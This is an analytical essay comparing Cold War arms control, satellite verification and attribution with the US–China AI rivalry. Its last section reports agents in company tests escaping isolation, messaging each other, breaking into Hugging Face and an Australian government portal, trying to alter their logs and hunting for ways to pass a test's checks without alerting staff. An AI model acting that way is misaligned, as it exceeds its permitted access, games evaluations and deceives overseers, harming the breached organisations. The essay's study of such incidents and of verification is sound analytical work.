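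The decisions people made are better evidence of whether the mechanisms worked than the number of peaceful years. Kennedy sought a trade because he feared nuclear war, and Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he understood that a real attacker would send more. These cases give some reason to think deterrence helped prevent war, even though it could apparently have failed because of one captain aboard B-59. There is much less reason to credit bipolarity separately. The two main powers were also the only two with huge nuclear arsenals, were mostly separated by an ocean, and had little trade to quarrel over. Bipolarity and these other conditions could all have helped keep the peace, but they were present together almost throughout the Cold War. Separating their effects would require comparable rivalries under different conditions, such as one among five equal nuclear powers and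 one between two powers without nuclear weapons.

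## Whether each side can see what the other has

The United States had been in an arms race with the Soviet Union for more than a decade before it could count Soviet missiles. Until 1961 its intelligence agencies mostly guessed the number, and their estimates were far too high.

### How missiles became countable

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. That November, American intelligence forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA volume on the episode, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where the number came from. Air force analysts had earlier predicted 500 long-range bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, they in effect reused the number for ICBMs.

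By early 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The army and navy gave much lower figures, but few people took these seriously, partly because both services were competing with the air force for money. The air force had just as obvious an interest in a high figure, because it wanted thousands of missiles of its own. Newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had hundreds of working launchers, and Kennedy made the "missile gap" a major issue in that year's election, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence official's recollection.

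One reason for doubt was that the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs by August 1958, while the company that built the American Atlas missile expected to need at least 20 tests before a missile was ready for service. But nobody knew how long to wait for more tests before concluding that none were coming. Bird and Bird describe this as having to prove a negative. One photograph could show that a launch site existed, but showing that there were only a few meant photographing every place where one might be. Intelligence officers at the US Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

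The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 aircraft. American analysts knew roughly what to look for, because the missiles had to travel by rail and launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test range. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where missiles were likely to be. The air force dissented and estimated about 50 launchers.

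The agencies could now also forecast the number of launchers, because even a hurried launch complex took about 18 months to build. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, while the air force forecast 250. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number in October 1963 at 105 to 120. By October 1972 the analysts were giving an exact figure, 1,527 launchers, according to a declassified document on the archive site The Black Vault, but they were unsure whether Moscow intended 120 of them for targets in Europe.

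In 1972 the two governments gave this kind of spying legal protection. In the agreement on long-range missiles, reprinted by the National Academies, each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures", though neither had to change its existing building practices. The treaty on missile defences contained the same promises, and a joint commission handled complaints. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* points out that both agreements relied on each side's own equipment instead of on-site inspections, which negotiators had failed to agree on for underground nuclear tests a decade earlier.

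Photographs were not enough to check every treaty limit. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell which missile it was from the reading, without opening it. Under the treaty, each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one missile factory in the other country.

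The worst failure involved a technology that more closely resembles AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then expanded a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Satellites photographed the buildings but couldn't show what was growing in the tanks. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

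### What outsiders can and cannot observe of AI

A large AI data centre is about as easy to find as a missile base. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to cover 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so a rival gets some warning of new capacity, as Cold War rivals did of new launch complexes.

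For example, Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* has an August 2026 image of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It shows coloured smears on some of the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning and the building was in use. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from the power and the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's power at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a yardstick.

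Estimates of computing capacity based on power use depend heavily on the type of chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Someone who knew only that Horinger used 170 MW, and assumed it ran on H100s, would infer that it had about 130,000 of them. That would overstate its computing capacity by 60 per cent, because Horinger's Huawei chips need more power than H100s for the same work.

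Chip sales provide a second source of evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate which countries have the chips. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and Chinese developers have rented capacity abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without a measure such as requiring sellers to identify their customers.

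Outsiders can also examine published models directly, and can test an open-weight model for months. In the British hacking tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so they show roughly what closed models could do about half a year earlier. An open-weight model also shows the least its developer can do, since the developer may have a better model it has not released.

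It can be unclear how even a published model was trained. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, but Cunningham was still examining in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* whether the company had trained it on Huawei's chips. The answer matters to Washington because it affects whether American export controls can hold China back.

Algorithms are much harder to see than buildings, because a developer can adopt a better training method overnight in the same data centre. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, though not everyone in Washington was convinced at first. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, argues that a comparable way of detecting superintelligence is unlikely, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap and capable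 models as evidence that a rival's progress is hard to gauge.

Unreleased models and stolen weights leave almost no trace that a satellite could find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The owner may not notice a theft, because the original is still there. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

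Data centres may also become easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. A buried 200 MW reactor could run about 150,000 H100s without drawing on the public grid. The amount of computing chips do per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing would need a quarter of the power after three years.

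### One data centre, watched for a year

Suppose an American analyst knows Horinger's capacity exactly and also knows that a single developer uses all of it for a year. An H100 can carry out roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, the total is

81,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^27 operations.

This is the AI equivalent of counting launchers. But the analyst wants to know how capable a model the developer could train, and that also depends on algorithmic progress, meaning how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Published estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many H100s, using today's methods, would match Horinger's present chips using the methods of one or two years from now.

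| Assumed algorithmic progress | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 243,000 | 729,000 |
| 16 times a year | 1.3 million | 21 million |
| 60 times a year | 4.9 million | 292 million |

Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Even if the analyst has assessed the building correctly, estimates of what Horinger could do in a year's time range from about a fifth of what Colossus 2 can do with today's methods to four times what Colossus 2 can do with them.

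The high end of the 1961 estimate, 10 to 25 launchers, was two and a half times the low end, or five times with the air force's dissent included. For Horinger, the high end is 20 times the low end after one year and 400 times after two. The missile gap at its worst was an error of about the same size as the one-year range, since the agencies had forecast up to 200 launchers when there may have been as few as 10. Satellites corrected that error, but they would not narrow the range for Horinger.

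These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because a model's abilities grow much more slowly than the compute used to train it. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, the previous generation. A 20-fold difference is therefore a large part of one generation, which is still more than enough to hide a seven-month lead.

The estimates also measure different things. The low one comes from Epoch AI researchers, who compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of almost three each year. The high one comes from Aaron Scher, who analyzed models from 2023 to 2025 using broader test scores, which include gains from later stages of training. He estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier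 model's performance fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

Catching up is easier than leading, because followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. The figure of 60 may therefore be relevant to whether Horinger could match last year's best American model, but it is a poor guide to whether Horinger could surpass every known model. Neither figure would reveal a breakthrough that a laboratory had kept secret, which is what a rival would fear most.

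### The case that AI is more open than an arsenal

In the 1950s no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and Khrushchev could boast about missiles he didn't have. CIA scientists worked out the ICBM's size, weight and accuracy from radar and intercepted signals during test flights. In 2026 the US government could test DeepSeek's V4 Pro directly to find out how good it was. Developers in both countries report scores on public benchmarks, and many publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in testing and what dangers the developer found. Customers can also check whether a company has exaggerated its model's abilities.

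Commercial pressure supports this openness. A hidden missile is still useful to the military that hid it, but a company earns nothing directly from a model it keeps to itself, and the cost of training gives it a strong reason to sell soon. As long as private firms lead, a government can learn a great deal about its rival's AI by being a customer.

This is a good argument about ordinary competition, but such openness is voluntary. MAIM works only if each state notices the other's bid for dominance before it succeeds, and a government making such a bid would probably tell its developers to stop publishing. The silence might reveal the bid. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The openness is also unequal, because the best Chinese models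 are often open-weight and the best American ones are not. Beijing can use the American models that companies sell, but it can't remove their safeguards to see what they would do for the US military.

Public tests do not provide an agreed unit either, which is partly why measures of the gap between the two countries differ so much. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms inspectors relied on physical measurements, which trained experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can yet show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to work out what individual parts of a model compute, but their methods do not produce evidence that all experts would accept.

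### What inspectors could prove

Several proposals from 2025 would add inspections to what states can see for themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. The paper says this should be straightforward for large data centres, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. Under the draft, states would also promise, as in 1972, not to interfere with national technical means. The paper cites the START I treaty of 1991, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

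Undeclared data centres are harder to check than declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, so that cheating missed by one layer might be caught by another. Infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply cooling and electrical equipment could help find hidden clusters of chips. Inspectors could check building plans for concealed rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. These methods would work less well if developers learned to spread training over many small sites, but whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners would still be useful.

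*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also takes the atomic energy agency as its model, and cites the agency's discovery of undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. But an Iranian exile group had publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before the inspectors first visited it. The example is therefore weaker evidence for inspections than it first appears, though it supports the emphasis on human sources, as Pasechnik's defection did.

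The most ambitious idea is to have the chips supply the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could certify what the chip has done or enforce agreed limits on it. It might confirm that a training run had stayed below a certain size, or that the developer had carried out agreed safety tests. If inspectors could get their answer from it without the model being exposed, it would resemble the neutron detector of the INF Treaty. Such a device would have to solve the problem that worried Daley, that monitors of training runs would learn too many secrets.

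Both governments would have to trust the device. Chinese officials would suspect a secret weakness in an American design, and Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the two countries design a new device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each country could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each country could also build the sealed casing for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make the casing hard to open. This duplication works best with two blocs that distrust each other, so bipolarity would make verification easier in this case.

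Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they take apart perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and 95 per cent for 3,000. Training a frontier model in secret would take tens of thousands of altered chips, so inspectors would almost certainly pick one, and would catch the cheat if they could recognise the alteration. But a spy trying to smuggle out a finished model might need to alter only one device, and inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it.

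| Method | What it could prove | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large data centre exists and is running | The use of the chips; small or buried sites | In use now |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | A secret project exists, and perhaps how it works | Projects whose staff stay loyal | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within a year |
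| Inspection of declared sites | How many chips are there, and whether they are off | Undeclared sites | Methods exist, but governments must agree to visits |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where each chip went | Chips sold before tracking began | Needs a registry and the chipmakers' help |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | What a chip computed, or that it will obey a limit | Ordinary chips; tampering that inspectors don't recognise | Some components exist, but no version that rival states trust |

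Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but a very reliable one would take longer. The protection against physical tampering is the least developed part, because engineers can prove much less about a sealed casing than about software. Another obstacle is that developers already own millions of chips without the extra processor. Inspectors would have to register those chips or wait for them to become obsolete. Until then, governments could verify a limit on data centres much more easily than a limit on what developers do inside them.

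A blind trial could settle much of the disagreement. Several developers would seal records of their unreleased models, including each model's scores on an agreed set of tests. One team of analysts would try to estimate those scores from satellite images, power data, chip sales and published models. A second team would do the same with the help of inspections and, once they exist, hardware-enabled guarantees. After a year, the developers would open the records to check both teams' estimates.

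The errors should be small compared with the seven-month gap between the two countries. If the first team usually came within two months of the truth, national technical means would carry over to AI largely unchanged from 1972. If only the second team did, governments could see enough only with each other's consent, as under the INF Treaty. If both teams failed, no agreement could rest on the capabilities of unreleased models, although an agreement limiting chips might still work. At least one developer in the trial should try to deceive both teams, because methods that work only on honest participants would have missed Biopreparat.

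## Whether there is a clear adversary and a clear weapon

When American analysts saw a new missile in a satellite photograph of a Soviet field, they knew whose it was and what it was for. Both are harder to determine with AI. A data centre in Malaysia can hold American chips, belong to a Singaporean company and train a model for a customer in Hangzhou, who may sell it to retailers, militaries or both.

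Waltz's argument only needs each power to know who would resist it, and Washington and Beijing have little doubt about that, even though American politicians disagree about what to call China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy" on 16 November 2026, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Three days later President Trump told Xi Jinping "You're my friend", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Cold War leaders made friendly gestures too, as when Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev embraced in Vienna six months before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. However, Washington and Beijing also depend on each other in ways that Washington and Moscow never did.

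### Ties the superpowers did not have

Even in 1979, a good year, US–Soviet trade came to only about $4.5 billion, roughly 1 per cent of American goods trade, and much of it was grain. The United States traded about $580 billion in goods with China in 2024, or 11 per cent of its total, according to US Census Bureau figures. That fell to about $415 billion in 2025, after new tariffs, but was still about 7 per cent of the total.

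The two countries' scientists also work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Stanford's AI Index found in 2023 that the number of joint AI papers had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but had grown by only 2 per cent in the last year of that period. *Wired* magazine examined the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 of them, or about 3 per cent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

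In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published a way of building much deeper neural networks, and most large models now use a version of it. During the Cold War, no American company ran a comparable missile laboratory in Moscow. Shared research gives each country some idea of what the other's scientists are doing, but it probably does little to restrain a government in a crisis, because scientists have no say in what the government decides. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two governments cooperate much less than the two countries' researchers do.

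### Whether trade restrains a crisis or supplies weapons for one

An old argument for trade is that it gives countries more to lose from a war, so they avoid one. The American political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue. A government that relies on a rival's goods and expects to lose them may prefer to fight before it grows weaker. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor four months after the United States cut off Japan's oil supply.

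The superpowers had little trade to cut off. Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 to punish it for invading Afghanistan, but it bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead. American farmers were furious, and Reagan lifted the embargo the following year.

Washington has more leverage over China's AI developers. Its export controls used to cover chip shipments, and the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies therefore rented chips they could not buy. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

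The department issued a rule against this practice on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. That is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil generally need a licence too, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

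The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An obvious option was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors and military equipment. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to earlier American chip controls, then suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and the suspension was about to expire. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

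On 24 November, a week after its threat, the ministry extended the suspension. This is some evidence that the ties restrain both governments. Beijing had a painful weapon ready and a public reason to use it, but held back. Days earlier, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero had told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of further American export controls, and that bringing back its separate controls on rare earths would wreck the truce. Washington also feared such controls after they helped push it to back down in the 2025 trade war.

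The restraint may not last. The extension runs only to 27 January 2027, and the wider truce expires on 10 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing system and its ban on exports for American military use remain in force. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

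Companies may also be unable to obey both governments. New Chinese investment rules that took effect on 1 December let Beijing restrict foreign companies that harm Chinese investors. Nikolai Kulyasov, an academic quoted in Kommersant's *Капитал с поднебесной защитой* (2026), thinks Beijing could freeze the assets of companies that enforce American export controls against Chinese ones.

If Copeland is right, the danger grows as each government expects to lose its supplies. The November rule gives Chinese developers another reason to replace American chips, while US officials urge other countries to buy their minerals outside China. If these efforts succeed, the next embargo will do less damage, but each side will have less to lose from a complete break. All the evidence from November comes from a trade dispute, so it is weak evidence about how either government would behave after a cyberattack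 that killed people.

### What a new data centre reveals about intentions

On 30 November China announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need licences. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as retaliation for American restrictions on robots in July, not as the threatened response to the chip rule. The licences apply to robots that meet performance thresholds, which, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), include communicating by radio or satellite, moving at 20 kilometres an hour or more, and working reliably above 55°C or below −30°C. An official could check much of this by timing a robot and testing it at those temperatures.

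There is no such test for a general-purpose AI model. Finding a flaw in a program is much of the work of breaking into it, so a model that helps owners fix their software can also help attackers. A model that can plan a supermarket's deliveries can also help plan an army's fuel supply.

Both governments therefore pay close attention to who the customer is. The American rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. China's remaining ban covers dual-use goods for American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains, so a civilian factory may be able to buy gallium that an arms maker can't. Washington also tries to account for how chips are used. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that it exempts chips that run commercial recommender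 systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. But an operator could later use the same chips for something else.

How little a government learns from seeing a new data centre can be put in numbers. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing is preparing a bid for military dominance through AI. Suppose also that China would build a large data centre this year with a probability of 95 per cent if it were making such a bid, and 90 per cent if it only wanted economic growth. When the building appears, Washington should raise its estimate to

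(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 21 per cent.

Suppose that Washington sees a missile silo instead, and that China would build one with a probability of 90 per cent if it were preparing for war and 5 per cent otherwise. The same calculation raises the estimated probability that China is preparing for war from 20 to 82 per cent. A rival learns about as little from the release of a new model as from the data centre, because a company that only wanted customers would have released it too. A government would learn more from behaviour that made little commercial sense, such as a developer turning away paying customers to free its chips for an unexplained project.

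### Telling defence from attack

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. He argued that this depends on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and whether defence or attack has the advantage.

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
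|---|---|---|
| Observers can tell defence from attack | Very stable: peaceful states can arm for defence and recognise each other | No security dilemma, but an aggressor may attack; its preparations give some warning |
| Observers cannot tell them apart | States alarm each other, but can usually protect themselves without threatening much | Most dangerous: each state arms or strikes early because it cannot trust the others |

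Jervis counted the ability to retaliate as a kind of defence, since it protects a country by deterring attack. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy silos but could easily destroy cities, so a state that built them was evidently preparing to retaliate rather than strike first. That part of the nuclear rivalry belonged in the safest cell of his table.

AI belongs in the bottom row. The chip rule is an example of the problem. Washington says it protects national security, while Beijing says the Americans have stretched national security to cover ordinary business. Both may be sincere, because a rule that keeps computing power from a weapons designer also keeps it from a company that makes chatbots.

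It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ from one target to the next. AI helps defence because a software company can run a model over its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker with the same model needs only one unrepaired flaw. A hospital may take months to install a repair, and some power stations run on control equipment that nobody has updated for years.

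If that is right, governments could make the rivalry safer by getting such places to install repairs faster, even if nobody finds a way to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. Each government could do this at home, without a treaty or inspectors.

### Tracing an AI-run attack

Suppose someone uses an AI agent to shut down the pumps of an American water company while Washington and Beijing are already arguing over Taiwan. Investigators trying to find the culprit would go through roughly these steps:

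1. They read the company's logs to see what the intruder did. Thousands of commands an hour with no pauses would suggest that software was doing the work.
2. They trace the connections to a server and ask its owner who was renting it.
3. They compare the intruder's tools and methods with those of known hacking groups.
4. They look for human traces, such as working hours, spelling mistakes or an email address that someone has used before.
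5. Intelligence agencies search intercepted messages and question their sources inside suspect governments.
6. Political leaders decide whether the evidence is good enough to accuse anyone.

An AI agent leaves fewer human traces because it works at all hours and writes fluently in many languages. An attacker could also tell it to imitate another group's habits.

Attackers who use a closed model leave a new kind of evidence with its developer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could investigate because the hackers were using its service. But it published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check the link to the Chinese state.

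A developer has no such records when someone runs an open-weight model on other machines. Even if investigators recognised the model from its style, they would learn who made it but not who used it. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, hackers from any country might choose one, and their attacks would then show some signs of Chinese origin.

Rented servers make the attacker even harder to identify, especially if the customer pays through a front company in another country. The November rule may help slightly, since chip exporters must now ask whether foreign data centres check who owns their customers. But a model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of 16 H100s, about a fiftieth of the rule's threshold.

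A third party could set the two powers against each other by making an attack look Chinese. It might download a Chinese model, rent a few servers in Shanghai, copy the published methods of a Chinese hacking group and attack a US water company during Chinese office hours. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict between two great powers started by an outsider. An outsider would have needed a nuclear weapon to start one convincingly then, but this attack would need only skill and a modest budget.

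The confusion does not have to be deliberate. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

### What past attributions leave open

Governments have nevertheless traced many cyberattacks to other states, including one designed to look like North Korea's work. The malware, which disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained false clues, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery within weeks. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

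| Attack | Country accused | Time until the US government accused it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | Under 4 weeks |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Under 8 months |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Russia | 32 months |

These delays overstate the difficulty of attribution, because a government may know who was responsible long before it finds it useful to say so. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that major attacks are easier to attribute than minor ones, because they take more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and because the victim tries harder to find out who did it. On this view, an attack serious enough to start a war would be among the least likely to stay anonymous.

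AI weakens the first part of that argument, since an agent can do much of the preparation that used to expose the people behind an attack. The second part still holds, and intercepted messages and spies are still useful, because someone has to give the agent its orders. But the record of past successes is a biased sample, because it includes only attacks that governments attributed correctly. Nobody knows how many others they blamed on the wrong country or never noticed. Most of the attacks in the record also happened when the victim had time to wait for an answer.

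If a third party attacked the water company, Beijing would be in the best position to clear itself, because it could obtain the rental records of the servers in Shanghai. But American officials might well suspect Beijing of forging them. Even a correct trace to a Chinese company's machines would not show whether the government had ordered the attack, a customer had carried it out, or the company's own agent had acted without instructions.

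## Whether private AI firms can start crises that governments do not control

Private companies built much of the American nuclear arsenal, but they did not control its use. Convair, for example, made the Atlas missile but could not launch it, because the air force owned the finished missiles and its officers decided when to use them. In the Soviet Union, even the designers worked for the state. Government ownership did not prevent surprises, as Kennedy and Khrushchev found on 27 October 1962, but each leader could use his chain of command to ask what had happened and order people to stop.

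An American president has no chain of command over an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models, run them on computers they own or rent, and test versions that government officials may not have seen. If one of their agents breaks into a foreign network, the company holds the records of what the agent did, but its staff may not have read them.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in the versions it gives customers. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test.

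Most of the agents already had the right answers. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's own version of the test did not include. An intelligence agency investigating the attack on Hugging Face would have been unlikely to guess this motive.

Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI looking into the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated themselves over several days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents over the week and reports attempts to tamper with logs. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, at least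 a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own work, and none alerted a human. Log tampering would be awkward in a dispute between governments, because a company accused of spying would offer its logs as its defence.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before, and disclosed this on 21 July. OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company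 missed several such warnings.

Other companies have had similar incidents. The week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic announced that its agents had left their test environment and entered three companies' systems, according to the newsletter Interruptrr. The newsletter also mentions cases at Meta and at Britain's AI Security Institute. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

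Another case is probably Chinese. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that international researchers watched more than a dozen agents try to get into Amap, Alibaba's map service, about 2,800 times from 28 September to 8 October. The agents were presumably running on Chinese models in Tencent's cloud. When Amap's defences intervened, the agents looked for ways around them, but the researchers found no sign that they reached any closed systems. The agents seem to have been looking for answers to questions such as which entrance to use at a particular site.

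### The 84 days before Australia knew

The Australian case shows how long a government can go without knowing that a foreign company's agent has been inside its systems. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

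TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates of the breach, its discovery and the notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the Australian government later had to publish.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
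| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

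The delay was 83 days, whether counted in American or Australian dates. The usual figure of 84 comes from mixing the two, since it was already 19 June in Canberra when the agent got in.

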